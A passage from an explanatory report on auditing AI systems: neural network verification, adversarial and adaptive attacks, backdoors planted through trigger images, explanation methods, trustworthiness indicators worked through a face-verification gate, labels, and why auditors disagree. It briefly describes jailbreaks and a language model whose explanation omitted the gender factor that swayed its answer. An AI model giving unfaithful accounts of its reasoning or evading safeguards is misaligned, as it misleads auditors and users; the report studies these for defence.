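Nobody can test every picture within distance ε, so verification programs analyse whole sets of inputs at once. A program represents the permitted inputs as a simple shape, such as a box defined by a lower and an upper limit for each colour value. It then calculates, layer by layer, which outputs could result. If all of these outputs are correct, the program has proved the property.

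To keep the calculation manageable, the program uses shapes that are larger than the true sets. Suppose two neurons both pass on the same number x, which lies between 0 and 1, and the next neuron subtracts one from the other, so the result is always 0. A program that keeps only the limits for each neuron will calculate that the result lies between −1 and 1, so it can't prove that the result is below 0.6. If it splits the range of x into two halves, the limits for each half are −0.5 and 0.5, which is enough for the proof. A large network may need an extremely large number of such splits. In 2021, according to Berghoff and colleagues, methods that gave complete guarantees worked only for small and medium-sized networks.

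Researchers compare these programs in an annual competition. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and eleven in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A typical task is to prove pointwise robustness for one image of a handwritten digit.

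Verification has progressed since 2021, when researchers had mostly verified simple classifiers. The winning program of 2026, α,β-CROWN, combines calculated limits with splitting and can also handle transformers, the type of network behind large language models. A new format for specifying properties lets one property refer to the same network more than once. This should help with fairness, because checking that an applicant's gender never changes a decision requires comparing two runs of one network. Even so, Ladner and colleagues describe neural network verification as an open problem.

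A proof may also not apply exactly to the program that runs in the product. Many proofs treat numbers as exact, but computers round them, and rounding can change the result near the boundary between two answers. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that narrowly missed the specified limits, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct.

In 2026 the organisers therefore checked every counterexample in one fixed software environment. The input had to meet the limits exactly. If only the output missed the limits, and by no more than 0.0001, the team still got full points, but the counterexample no longer counted against another team's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases may still give different results on other software. An auditor could avoid most such cases by requiring a safety margin in the property itself.

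### Proofs written by AI

AI systems now write long mathematical proofs that a separate program, called a proof checker, can verify step by step. This could help with some of the difficulties above. Verification tools are complicated and may contain errors, which is why the competition deducts 150 points for a wrong result and awards only ten for a right one. If a machine-checked proof showed that a tool's calculations are sound, including the rounding, an auditor would not have to trust the tool's programmers. AI might also find better ways to calculate the limits for large networks.

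However, a proof checker confirms only that a conclusion follows from the definitions. "The app recognises melanomas in ordinary household lighting" cannot be proved until somebody defines mathematically which pictures count as taken in ordinary lighting. If the definition leaves out yellow lamps, the app can still fail under a yellow lamp even though the proof is correct.

AI can suggest definitions, and writing one down often exposes unnoticed assumptions. But people who know how the system will be used have to judge whether the definition fits that use. Better proofs also don't help when the system lacks the property. The traffic-sign assistant misread almost four in five of the attacked images, so it needs a better network.

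### Security against attackers who adapt

An attack on a trained network is an optimisation problem in which the attacker looks for the small change to an input that most increases the network's error. The traffic-sign audit used projected gradient descent (PGD), which calculates how the error responds to each pixel, changes the picture slightly to increase the error, and repeats this many times. If the total change exceeds the permitted limit, PGD reduces it to fit. If PGD had found no successful attack, the auditors would have learned only that this search had failed.

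An adaptive attacker studies the defence and designs an attack to get around it. Some defences hide the gradient, which describes how the error responds to each pixel. PGD then fails, although the pictures that fool the network still exist. The attacker can train a similar network, attack that one and try the resulting pictures on the original. The attacker can also send the system many queries and improve a picture by trial and error. Neither method requires the network's parameters, so keeping them secret does not make the network secure.

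In 2021, Berghoff and colleagues reported that adaptive attackers could circumvent most proposed defences, and that combining several defences was not always better than using the strongest one alone. They considered adversarial training one of the most promising defences. The developer adds attacked pictures to the training data, but this protects only against the kinds of attack used in training. Certified defences go further because they come with a proof that the system resists one precisely described attack, such as a sticker that covers a limited part of the image. An auditor can rely on such a proof only for that attack.

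An attacker can plant a backdoor in a network by adding training pictures that contain a small trigger, such as a coloured square, and have false labels. The network learns to give the false label to pictures that contain the trigger but otherwise behaves normally, so tests on pictures without the trigger do not reveal the backdoor. Researchers can search for backdoors by looking for pictures that the network processes differently from others in the same category, but this works only in some cases.

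BSI has since turned its work on cars into process guidelines for deriving and evaluating AI security requirements in vehicles. It submitted them in January 2025 to GRVA, the United Nations working party on automated vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, *Federal Office for Information Security*). A common process should make audits more consistent, but it can't guarantee that auditors will test for attacks that are invented later.

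### Arguing that a system is safe

Safety depends on the whole product. For example, a car that misreads a speed limit may still be safe if it also checks a digital map. Berghoff and colleagues found that existing standards for safety-critical software did not fully apply to AI.

They suggested a structured argument instead, in which the developer states claims, gives evidence for each and explains how the evidence supports it. The claim might be that a delivery robot stops for pedestrians, and the evidence might include test drives and an analysis of the brakes. Assessors also write counterclaims, such as that the camera may miss a child against a low sun, and the developer must answer them. This makes assessors less likely to look only for supporting evidence. The method works for almost any technology, but the result is still a judgement, and its quality is limited by which counterclaims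 people thought of.

### Explanations as audit evidence

Explanation methods are supposed to show why a network gave a particular answer. Most work on a network after training, and Berghoff and colleagues divided those that explain single decisions into three groups:

| Method | How it works | What an auditor may conclude | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Changes parts of the input and records how the output changes | This change did or did not affect this answer | The changed input may be unlike anything the system will meet |
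| Surrogate, such as LIME | Fits a simple model to the network's answers for many similar inputs | What the simple model relies on, and how well it matches the network on those inputs | The result depends on how the inputs are chosen and the model is fitted |
| Structure-based, such as LRP | Traces the output back through the layers to the input | Which parts of the input received most weight under the method's own rules | The auditor needs access to the network's internal structure |

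These methods have found real faults. LRP showed that one network recognised horses by a copyright tag on the photographs, and explanation methods also exposed a network that detected pneumonia by the word "portable" on X-ray images. An explanation suggests a possible fault, which an auditor can then test by experiment, for example by removing the tag and checking whether the answer changes.

A reassuring explanation is weak evidence that a program will withstand attacks. In the traffic-sign audit, the program met the requirement on explanations because the most influential parts of the image lay on the sign itself, yet it was right for only about a fifth of the attacked images.

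Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) also give a mathematical reason for caution in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*. They study classification and regression on tabular data, such as loan applications. They start with all the functions that the model could be, given what the user knows, and keep those that give the observed answer. They call an explanation uninformative if it does not narrow down the model's possible answers for other cases.

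Several popular kinds of explanation are provably uninformative when the model may be arbitrarily complex. One of them is the gradient, which shows how the output changes with each feature at a given point. Suppose a credit model gives an applicant who earns €40,000 a score of 0.60, and the score rises at a rate of 0.01 per €1,000 at that point. If that rate held, the score at €45,000 would be about 0.65. But the curve could bend sharply just after €40,000, so the score at €45,000 could be almost anything.

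Explanations become informative if the user also knows that the model is simple or changes slowly. If the slope in the example can't change by more than 0.001 for each further €1,000, the score at €45,000 must lie between 0.6375 and 0.6625. An auditor therefore needs a guarantee about how smoothly the model behaves before relying on an explanation, and this is hard to obtain for a large network. Collecting more explanations does not solve the problem, because the negative results also hold for any finite number of them.

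An audited company also has an interest in explanations that look harmless. Günther and colleagues cite research showing that explanation methods often give conflicting results and that a dishonest provider can manipulate many of them. BSI's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context* (2025) questions whether such methods can be used securely and reliably in assessments. Its intended readers include committee members working to implement the AI Act.

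### Trade-offs and two strategies

Improving one property often makes another worse. Berghoff and colleagues give several examples in their 2021 white paper. A more complex model may be harder to interpret and defend. A broader task requires more training and test data and makes verification harder. Using ready-made external models and data saves money, but they may contain backdoors. Stronger defences often reduce performance on ordinary inputs.

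Suppose a defence raised the traffic-sign assistant's accuracy under attack from 21% to 60% but lowered its ordinary accuracy from 99% to 92%. It would reduce total errors only if attackers had tampered with more than about 15% of signs. Few roads are likely to have that much tampering. But someone who tampers with a single sign may choose the most dangerous junction, so the error count alone is not enough to judge the defence.

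In their white paper, Berghoff and colleagues recommended two strategies. The first was to make systems easier to audit by restricting the task, keeping the model simple and giving auditors full access, or to avoid using AI at all where the risk is too great. The second was to invest in research so that auditors could eventually handle more complex systems. They wanted to pursue both, starting with selected critical uses and building a set of tools that auditors could adapt to other uses.

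For a company that needs a certificate soon, the first strategy still looks better, because verification is easier for small networks and the results of Günther and colleagues favour simple models. But the system must enforce the restriction. An app approved only for well-lit photographs, for example, must detect and reject dark ones, and detecting unfamiliar inputs can also be hard. The second strategy has become more important as developers have moved to larger models with wider uses, much as the white paper predicted.

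### General-purpose models

Mock, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) at Fraunhofer IAIS assess foundation models, large models that can serve many purposes, through the applications that developers build with them. An auditor can define right and wrong answers for a tax chatbot because it has a specific purpose. The underlying model has no single purpose, and for most of the seven properties there seems to be no agreed test of the model as a whole.

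Pointwise robustness does not carry over well to text because its definition needs a distance between inputs and a way to tell whether two outputs are the same. Adding "not" to a question is a tiny change that should alter the answer, while completely rewording the question may leave the correct answer unchanged. Two answers can also use different words and be equally correct.

Security is similarly difficult to test, because an attacker can type anything and the size of the change has no natural limit. Auditors can measure performance task by task, but a good result in translation does not show that the model gives good medical advice. The model's safety depends largely on how people use it. Traceability and risk management are the exceptions, because an auditor can examine a developer's records and procedures for any kind of model.

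Interpretability cannot be tested just by asking a language model to explain its answers, because the explanation may be wrong. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) describes a test in which Helen did badly on the maths questions in a job interview and John did well. Asked who was good at maths, the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose John. Its answer depended partly on gender, but its explanation gave gender no importance. An auditor who checked only the factors listed as important in the explanation would have missed this. The paper's remedy is to give every sensitive factor a minimum chance of being checked, whatever importance the explanation gives it.

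According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), methods that analyse the model from outside can succeed but are not guaranteed to, because ordinary training rewards correct predictions without tying them to variables that could explain them. The alternative is to build interpretability in during training, which only the developer can do.

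## What could key trustworthiness indicators look like?

There is no agreed list of key trustworthiness indicators for AI systems. The idea comes from business, where managers track a small number of key performance indicators. A railway, for example, may track the share of trains that arrive less than six minutes late. The definition of "late" is public, staff count every train the same way, and the company sets a target. A key trustworthiness indicator would provide the same things for a property such as robustness or fairness: a public definition, a consistent way to measure it, and a target.

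Researchers do not yet agree on what to measure. *Evaluation methods and frameworks* (Scher, Kopeinik and colleagues, 2024) compares seven frameworks for evaluating trustworthy AI, which differ in the properties they cover and in how much technical detail they give an auditor. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 43 papers from two conferences on AI ethics. Transparency came up in 21 of the papers, robustness in four and safety in three, although engineers who study robustness probably publish mostly elsewhere. Some papers calculated error rates, while others asked users how much they trusted a system, which measures trust rather than trustworthiness. In 34 of the 43 papers, the researchers did not explicitly verify or validate their measures. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*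 (2024) also found little research on how to evaluate auditability.

### What an indicator has to specify

A single percentage is seldom enough. Suppose that one in every 1,000 people who walk up to an entrance gate is an impostor. A gate that opens for everybody makes the right decision 99.9% of the time, so its maker could truthfully advertise 99.9% accuracy. To rule out such claims, an indicator has to specify seven things:

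- Property: the quality that the number stands for, such as keeping strangers out.
- Population and conditions of use: who uses the system, where, and with what equipment.
- Metric: the formula, including which cases count.
- Test procedure: how the auditors choose the cases and run the test.
- Uncertainty: how far the result may be from the true value.
- Threshold: the pass mark, with the reason for it.
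- Expiry: the date or event after which the result no longer counts.

The reason for the threshold is easy to leave out, as happened with EmoPy's pass mark of 60%.

Expiry rules should also account for the different ways results go out of date. *A Comprehensive Framework for Ensuring the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* (Brunner, Frischknecht-Gruber et al., 2023) distinguishes model drift, which can occur when a system continues to learn in operation, from concept drift, in which laws, social values, hardware or other outside conditions change. A fixed expiry date can deal with slow changes, but a result should become invalid as soon as the model is retrained.

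One property may need several indicators. For reliability, the European Defence Agency lists performance on data like the training data, performance on somewhat different data, the ability to recognise very different data, and the quality of the system's confidence estimates. A system can do well on the first and badly on the rest.

Indicators also differ in where the numbers come from. Outcome indicators, such as the share of impostors that a gate admits, come from testing the system. Process indicators describe how the developer works, such as the share of software updates tested before release. They are easy to collect but, like a management system certificate, do not show how well the system performs. Operational indicators, such as complaints per month, come from the system in use. They reflect real conditions, but often nobody knows the right answers. For example, a gate's log does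 not record which of the people it admitted were impostors. An auditor therefore needs all three kinds.

### From abstract criteria to metrics: QUAIDAL

BSI's QUAIDAL catalogue shows how an abstract requirement can be made measurable. It deals with training data, which the AI Act requires to be relevant and representative, among other things, for high-risk systems. BSI published the first version as a draft in mid-2025 and invited comments, according to heise online's *Data quality*.

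BSI's catalogue has ten quality criteria, such as representativeness and diversity, and four levels. According to Silicon Saxony's *BSI* (2025), it translates abstract requirements into building blocks, then practical measures, and finally 143 metrics and methods. BSI released the catalogue in machine-readable form, which should make it easier for developers to build the checks into their own software.

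The following example is illustrative and does not come from the catalogue. The criterion is representativeness, the building block is the coverage of age groups, and the measure is to compare the ages of people in the training photographs with those of future users. Suppose 60% of the photographs show people under 40, 32% show people aged 40 to 59, and 8% show people aged 60 or over, while the shares among future users are 40%, 40% and 20%. The differences are 20, 8 and 12 percentage points. A simple metric is half their sum, 20 points, which means the developer would have to replace one photograph in five to match the users' ages.

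This number shows a gap but not whether it matters. A network might recognise older faces well when they make up 8% of the training photographs, or it might need more than 20%. Only a test of the finished system can show which is true. The photographs could also match the users' age distribution perfectly and still include hardly anyone with dark skin.

Other organisations are writing similar lists. *Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026), from ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body, defines 18 metrics. According to Help Net Security's *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI*, these fall into four groups, which cover usability, fairness, privacy and basic qualities such as completeness. prEN 18284, a draft European standard, also defines metrics for data set quality. If these lists give different formulas for the same property, their results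 will not be comparable.

Formulas can also contain judgements that are easy to overlook. *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment* (Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues, 2023) measures the timeliness of data as (1 − age / shelf life)^s, where experts choose both the shelf life and the exponent s. A four-year-old photograph with a shelf life of ten years scores 0.60 when s is 1 and 0.36 when s is 2. The paper's formula for correctness is 1 / (1 + d), where d is the distance between the recorded value and the true one. A record that places a building 500 metres from its true position scores 0.67 when d is in kilometres and 0.002 when d is in metres. An auditor who sees only the final score cannot know which shelf life, exponent or unit produced it.

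### A worked example: a face-verification gate

At the entrance gate of a research site, for example, a visitor holds a badge to a reader, a camera takes a picture, and software calculates how similar the face is to the photograph stored for that badge. The gate opens if the similarity reaches a set level; otherwise, a guard checks the visitor's papers. Specialists call this comparison face verification, because the software compares the face with one claimed identity instead of searching for it among many.

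All numbers in this example are invented. The site has 3,000 entries a day, or about 60,000 a month, and about 200 people a year try to enter with somebody else's badge.

| Indicator | What it measures | Result | Less favourable value | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False acceptance rate | Impostors admitted, out of all impostor attempts | 3 of 30,000 = 0.01% | 0.026% | At most 0.05% |
| False rejection rate | Rightful badge holders rejected, out of all their attempts | 180 of 12,000 = 1.5% | 1.7% | At most 2% |
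| Group ratio | Highest false rejection rate of any age group, divided by the lowest | 2.8% / 1.0% = 2.8 | 3.8 | At most 2 |
| Spoof acceptance | Fake faces accepted, for the most successful kind of fake | 6 of 300 = 2% | 3.9% | At most 5% |
| Calibration error | Average gap between stated and observed probability | 0.040 | 0.047 | At most 0.05 |
| Drift since approval | Change in the similarity scores | 0.046 | 0.05 | At most 0.1 |
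| Override rate | Rejected visitors whom the guard lets in | 890 of 917 = 97% | 96% to 98% | 95% to 99% |

The fourth column allows for chance by giving a plausible upper limit for the true value, at 95% confidence, or a range in the case of the override rate. The gate meets a requirement only if this limit or range does. The calculation treats all attempts as independent, but in practice the same few hundred testers would make many of them, so the real uncertainty would be larger.

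The owner wants fewer than one successful impostor in ten years. With 200 attempts a year, the gate must admit fewer than one impostor in 2,000, or 0.05%. The guard's desk can check 60 people a day, or 2% of entries, so the gate may falsely reject at most 2%. A stricter similarity level lowers the false acceptance rate but raises the false rejection rate, so the auditors have to measure both at the same level. Otherwise the maker could advertise a false acceptance rate measured at a strict level alongside a false rejection rate measured at a lenient one.

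The false rejection rate rises with age, although the overall rate looks fine. The gate rejected 60 of 6,000 attempts by people under 40, 64 of 4,000 by people aged 40 to 59, and 56 of 2,000 by people aged 60 or over. The oldest group has to see the guard almost three times as often as the youngest. The limit of 2 is a decision about fairness that the owner should make with the people who use the gate. The auditors should fix the groups before the test, because if they check enough small groups, some will look badly served by chance.

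To test for spoofing, the testers presented 300 printed photographs, 300 faces on phone screens and 300 masks. The gate accepted none of the photographs, three of the screens and six of the masks. The indicator is the 2% rate for masks rather than the 1% average, because an attacker who knows about the masks will use one. The owner tolerates up to 5% because the guard can see the gate and should notice most masks. The result covers only the three kinds of fake the testers tried.

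When the gate rejects a visitor, the software also shows the guard the probability that this person is the rightful badge holder. The calibration error measures how accurate these probabilities are. In a trial, guards checked the papers of 1,000 rejected visitors:

| Probability stated by the software | Visitors | Rightful badge holders | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 700 | 697 | 0.996 |
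| 0.90 | 200 | 194 | 0.97 |
| 0.70 | 100 | 92 | 0.92 |

The formula is E = Σ (n_b / n) × |c_b − o_b|. For each group b, n_b is the number of visitors, c_b is the stated probability and o_b is the observed share, while n is the total number of visitors. The three groups contribute 0.004, 0.014 and 0.022, so E is 0.040. The owner accepts an average error of up to 0.05 because the guard checks the papers anyway. But in the last group the software is off by 22 percentage points, so the guard would suspect many honest people. This error can easily arise if the developer set the probabilities using test data in which impostors were far more common than at the gate.

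Once the gate is in use, the operator cannot recalculate the false acceptance rate, because nobody knows which of the admitted visitors were impostors. But the operator can check whether the distribution of similarity scores has changed since approval. Suppose 10% of the scores were low at approval, 30% medium and 60% high, and the shares this month are 15%, 35% and 50%. The population stability index, which banks use to monitor credit models, is the sum of (q_b − p_b) × ln(q_b / p_b) over the three bands, where p_b is the old share of scores in band b and q_b the new one. Here it is 0.046. A common rule of thumb treats values below 0.1 as stable. A higher value would show that the scores had shifted, perhaps because of a dirty lens or winter scarves, but not whether the gate was making more mistakes.

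The override rate needs a lower limit as well as an upper one. About 17 impostors a month try to get in, and the gate stops nearly all of them, so about 900 of the 917 visitors it rejected this month (98%) were probably entitled to enter. If guards admitted everybody, they would be ignoring the gate, and if they admitted only 60%, they would be turning away hundreds of colleagues. Even a rate of 98% does not prove that the guards admitted the right people, so the owner should also send testers with borrowed badges.

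All these results expire after a year, or earlier if the owner changes the software, the camera or the similarity level. For now, the gate meets six of the seven requirements and fails on the group ratio.

### Which indicators carry over to a chatbot or an agent?

For a chatbot, a false acceptance would be answering a request it should have refused, and a false rejection would be refusing a harmless question. Auditors can measure both, but with less certainty than at the gate, because reasonable people may disagree about whether a question about poisons is dangerous, while whether a badge belongs to a visitor is a matter of fact. Auditors also cannot draw a random sample of everything people will ask, so the rates hold only for the set of requests they tested.

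Group ratios carry over fairly well, because auditors can ask the same questions in several languages or dialects and compare the error rates. Calibration works for questions with checkable answers, such as those about tax deadlines, but makes little sense for help with a letter of condolence, which has no single right answer.

For a chatbot, the counterpart of a mask is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions. Auditors can measure how often known jailbreaks succeed. This indicator should expire much sooner than the one for masks, because anyone can try a new wording for free, whereas making a better mask takes skill and material. The drift indicator can track changes in the topics that users raise or in how often the chatbot refuses. The chatbot still needs a new test when the provider replaces the underlying model.

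An agent carries out tasks in several steps, using tools such as email or a payment system, so error rates for single steps can understate how often whole tasks fail. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its errors are independent and it never corrects them, it would complete a 50-step task without error only about 61% of the time (0.99^50 ≈ 0.61). Auditors should therefore measure error rates for whole tasks. They should also count irreversible actions separately, because an ordinary error rate gives a deleted database the same weight as a typing error.

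How useful the override rate is depends on how much control people have. Brunner and colleagues distinguish four levels: the system only assists and people make every decision; people confirm or correct what the system does; the system acts alone while somebody monitors it and can intervene; and the system acts without human intervention in all situations. A fully autonomous agent would have an override rate of zero however badly it worked. Even where people must approve each step, a low rate may mean only that they have stopped reading the requests.

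Some researchers have started to build sets of indicators for agents. According to *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026), Rabanser and colleagues chose properties such as robustness and safety, defined measures for each, combined them into one assessment, and tried it on established benchmarks.

### Can several indicators become one score?

A single trustworthiness score would be convenient for buyers. *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment* describes a method for calculating one, developed in Confiance.ai, a French research programme on AI for safety-critical systems such as aircraft and cars. Mattioli and colleagues acknowledge that trustworthiness cannot be "measured" in the strict sense, which would require a physical property and a reference quantity of the same kind, such as the metre for length. But assessors can place each of its attributes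 on some scale and combine the scales using methods from decision analysis.

The method has four steps:

1. Experts arrange the attributes in a tree. The overall assessment is at the root, and specific attributes are at the ends of the branches. The branches cover technology, interaction with users, ethics, and outside checks such as certification.
2. They choose a metric or another method of assessment for each specific attribute.
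3. They convert each result x_i to a score between 0 and 1, where 0 means that the property is absent and 1 that the system satisfies the criterion completely. This conversion is called a utility function, u_i.
4. They combine the scores with an aggregation function F, so that the overall score is F(u_1(x_1), ..., u_n(x_n)).

F must give 0 if all scores are 0 and 1 if all are 1, and it must never fall when one of the scores rises. The utility functions have to handle indicators that can be too high as well as too low. For example, the score for the gate's override rate would rise until the rate reaches about 98% and then fall.

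The simplest F is a weighted sum, in which more important attributes get larger weights. The weights can decide which system wins. The example below uses two invented systems:

| | Accuracy | Robustness | Equal weights | Accuracy weighs 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.775 | 0.810 |
| System B | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.790 | 0.792 |

System B leads when the weights are equal, but system A leads once the weight of accuracy passes about 0.55. No experiment on the two systems can show which weight is right, because the choice depends on what somebody cares about.

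Converting measurements to a common scale can also change the ranking. Suppose the experts decide that an accuracy of 0.70 is worthless and rescale it so that 0.70 becomes 0 and 1.00 stays 1. A's accuracy score is then 0.83 and B's is 0.33. With equal weights, A now leads by 0.72 to 0.56, although neither system has changed. Mehrotra and colleagues point out that there is no ground truth for converting a measurement such as accuracy into a degree of trustworthiness.

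A weighted sum also leaves out interactions between attributes, which matter in many uses. High accuracy, for example, is of little value if it disappears in the rain. Mattioli and colleagues therefore suggest the Choquet integral, which uses weights for combinations of attributes as well as for single ones. For two attributes, the result is the lower score plus a share of the difference between the two, and the share depends on which attribute has the higher score. If the share is 0.3 in both cases, A gets 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.705, and B gets 0.78 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.786. B's lead grows from 0.015 to about 0.08 because a share of 0.3 favours balanced scores.

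For the gate's seven indicators, experts have to supply seven weights that add up to 1 if they use a weighted sum, but 126 if they use a Choquet integral in its general form, which needs a weight for every combination of indicators. Few people could justify each of those 126 weights. In 2023, the aggregation step in Confiance.ai was still in progress.

Minimum thresholds for each property avoid much of this. If both accuracy and robustness must reach 0.70, A fails whatever the weights are. An average would also hide the gate's problem with older visitors behind six good results. However, with thresholds, a system that scores 0.69 on one property fails even if it is excellent on all the others, and the systems that pass are not ranked. Still, an auditor can explain a threshold by pointing to a specific harm, such as the number of impostors per decade. A weight of 0.6 is much harder to explain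 that way.

Thresholds therefore seem better for a certificate. Buyers who want a ranking can apply their own weights to the systems that have passed, if the certifier publishes the separate results. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* argues that a certifier that publishes a combined score should declare and justify the metrics, weights and rules in a standard format, so that oversight bodies can compare them across providers.

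### What labels do to their users

Most people will never read a table of indicators, so several organisations have proposed labels. VDE SPEC, a German specification, rates aspects of an AI system from A to G and combines these into an overall rating. Scher and colleagues compare it to the Nutri-Score on food. Adra-e's *Report on Selection of AI Trust Label* (2023), which the EU-funded project reissued for the public in 2025, collected labels, certificates, quality marks and codes of conduct, and selected eleven schemes for closer analysis. The selection was supposed to contain only schemes already in use, but it includes a mandatory label that a German commission had merely recommended. The report compares which legal requirements and indicators the schemes cover, not whether the labels help people.

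In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) tested how people react to the Swiss Digital Trust Label, whose 35 criteria cover security, data protection, reliability and fair user interaction. They interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 others, who matched the Swiss population in age and gender. Each survey participant chose a high-stakes case, such as a medical diagnosis, and a low-stakes case, such as route planning. Participants rated both systems from 0 to 100, read about the label, and then rated them again after being told that both had received it.

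| Average rating | Without the label | With the label |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.2 |

The increases are statistically significant but may be larger than the label's real effect. No control group rated the systems twice without seeing a label, and the participants could probably guess what the researchers were interested in. The systems were also hypothetical. The foundation that issues the label paid 2,500 Swiss francs towards the survey, though the researchers state that it had no part in the design or analysis. In another experiment, seals did not raise trust in general, only among participants who trusted the institution behind the seal.

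Even if the label really raises trust, that is not necessarily good, because the participants had no information about how well the systems worked. Some interviewees warned that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust". Scharowski and colleagues recommend putting such figures on the label or publishing them alongside it. A more informative experiment would give people systems with known error rates, label only those that pass a test, and measure whether people then rely more on the better ones.

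The interviews also showed that people may misread a label. Eleven of the twelve interviewees understood the security criterion as the label defines it, but only two understood "fair user interaction" that way. It would be clearer to state that the gate wrongly rejects 1.0% of people under 40 and 2.8% of people aged 60 or over. A missing voluntary label is just as hard to interpret, since the system may have failed the audit or its maker may never have applied for the label.

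People care who issues the label. In the survey, about 49% of the answers named the government as the right issuer, 37% a non-governmental organisation and only 5% a company. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) found more mixed views on self-certification in interviews about AI labels. The interviewees liked how quickly they could take in a label, but some needed details that a simple label leaves out. The labels also shifted the interviewees' priorities towards sustainability, so whoever chooses the properties on a label can influence what buyers care about.

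### What the numbers leave out

Critics object that indicators leave out a system's social setting and give companies a reason to game them. Mehrotra and colleagues judged that in 32 of the 43 papers they examined, the values intended for a system did not translate directly into what it achieved. The most common reason, in ten papers, was a poor fit with the social or institutional setting. Their example is an experiment on whether explanations help people judge the fairness of automated decisions. An explanation that satisfies a participant in a study may be of little use to someone who has just been refused a loan.

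The indicators for the gate have similar gaps. A group ratio of 2.8 does not show what it is like to wait for the guard every morning while younger colleagues walk through. None of the seven indicators would show that managers were using the entry log to check working hours.

The indicators would also not be hard to game. The owner could bring the group ratio down to 2.0 by making the gate reject 1.4% of people under 40 instead of 1.0%, which would help nobody. Or the owner could send older staff to a side entrance so that their rejections no longer count, just as a railway could improve its punctuality figures by cancelling late trains and not counting them. Mehrotra and colleagues warn of "ethics washing", in which an organisation meets the formal requirements without solving the underlying problem.

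Defenders of indicators can reply that auditors without numbers still have to make judgements, and that outsiders find those judgements harder to check. Numbers can also expose social harm. For example, ProPublica based its case against the COMPAS program on a comparison of error rates.

Some of the missing information can also serve as an indicator, such as how long visitors wait after the system wrongly rejects them or how many complaints are justified. To collect it, auditors have to examine the system where people use it, which is also one of the conditions in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*.

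Better definitions make indicators harder to game. If the owner of the gate also had to keep false rejections below 2% in every age group, treating younger people worse would no longer help, because the oldest group's false rejection rate would still be 2.8%. A rule that every entrance counts would deal with the side door. There will always be loopholes that nobody has thought of, so auditors need to revise indicators from time to time, even though this makes results from different years harder to compare.

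Mehrotra and colleagues accept formal requirements as a practical starting point, partly because a legal duty can secure money and staff for work that a company might otherwise neglect. They also ask developers to explain why they chose certain properties and how they combined them. Scharowski and colleagues add that auditors should talk to the people affected, so that a word like "fairness" on a label means what those people think it means.

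The critics are right that indicators cannot show whether a system should exist at all, so an auditor has to answer that question in words. If a badge and a guard would protect the research site well enough, scanning 3,000 faces a day may be unjustified even when the gate meets all seven requirements.

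## Why can two auditors reach different results on the same system?

Two competent auditors can test the same AI system and report different results, because each makes dozens of choices that no standard specifies. They may test different versions, ask different questions, set up the software differently or disagree about which answers are right. In 2024, three government institutes ran the same model on the same school maths questions, and their first scores ranged from 89.9% to 96.4%.

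Audit results are comparable if they meet two conditions. A system must get the same result, within a stated uncertainty, whichever auditor tests it. Buyers must also be able to use the results to rank systems tested by different auditors. If two auditors can differ by six points on the same system, a six-point lead over a competitor audited by someone else is little evidence that a system is better.

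### Where the differences come from

Suppose two auditors test a chatbot that answers questions about income tax. Each of the choices below is defensible.

| Choice | First auditor | Second auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and version | The language model alone, March version | The whole product with its filters, May version |
| Test sample | Questions from a textbook | Questions that taxpayers sent in |
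| Prompts and settings | The bare question, with a short limit on answers | An instruction to reason step by step, with no limit |
| Tools | None | A calculator and web search |
| Grader | A tax adviser | Another language model |
| Metric | Share of right answers over all attempts | Share of questions answered correctly at least once in five attempts |
| Threshold | 90% | 80% |

Two auditors can reach different results just because they use different metrics. If a chatbot has a 60% chance of getting each question right on each independent attempt, an auditor who scores one attempt per question will report about 60%. An auditor who counts a question as correct when at least one of five attempts is right will report about 99%, because 1 − 0.4^5 ≈ 0.99.

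Other differences are harder to notice. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government institutes, warns that two hosting companies may offer the same model with materially different capabilities. For example, one may store the model's parameters less precisely to save computing power, or accept shorter inputs. Answers can also vary even when an auditor sets the temperature, which controls how random they are, to zero.

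### When chance alone explains the gap

Now suppose the auditors make all these choices the same way, and each draws 200 questions at random from the same large pool. One finds 176 right answers (88%) and the other 186 (93%). With a pass mark of 90%, the chatbot fails one audit and passes the other.

The standard error shows how much a result typically varies from one random sample to the next. For a share p of right answers among n questions, it is √(p(1 − p)/n):

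- First auditor: √(0.88 × 0.12 / 200) ≈ 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points
- Second auditor: √(0.93 × 0.07 / 200) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 points
- Gap between them: √(0.023² + 0.018²) ≈ 0.029, or 2.9 points

The five-point gap is only about 1.7 times its standard error, and its 95% confidence interval, −0.7 to 10.7 points, includes zero. If the auditors did everything the same way, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 9% of the time. The intervals for the individual results, roughly 83.5% to 92.5% and 89.5% to 96.5%, both include the pass mark, so neither result is enough to tell whether the chatbot meets it. Each auditor would need about 1,650 questions to reduce the gap's margin of error to two points either way.

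A shared test set is cheaper. Suppose both auditors use the same 200 questions and again find 176 and 186 right answers. They can now compare their results question by question:

| | Second auditor: right | Second auditor: wrong |
|---|---|---|
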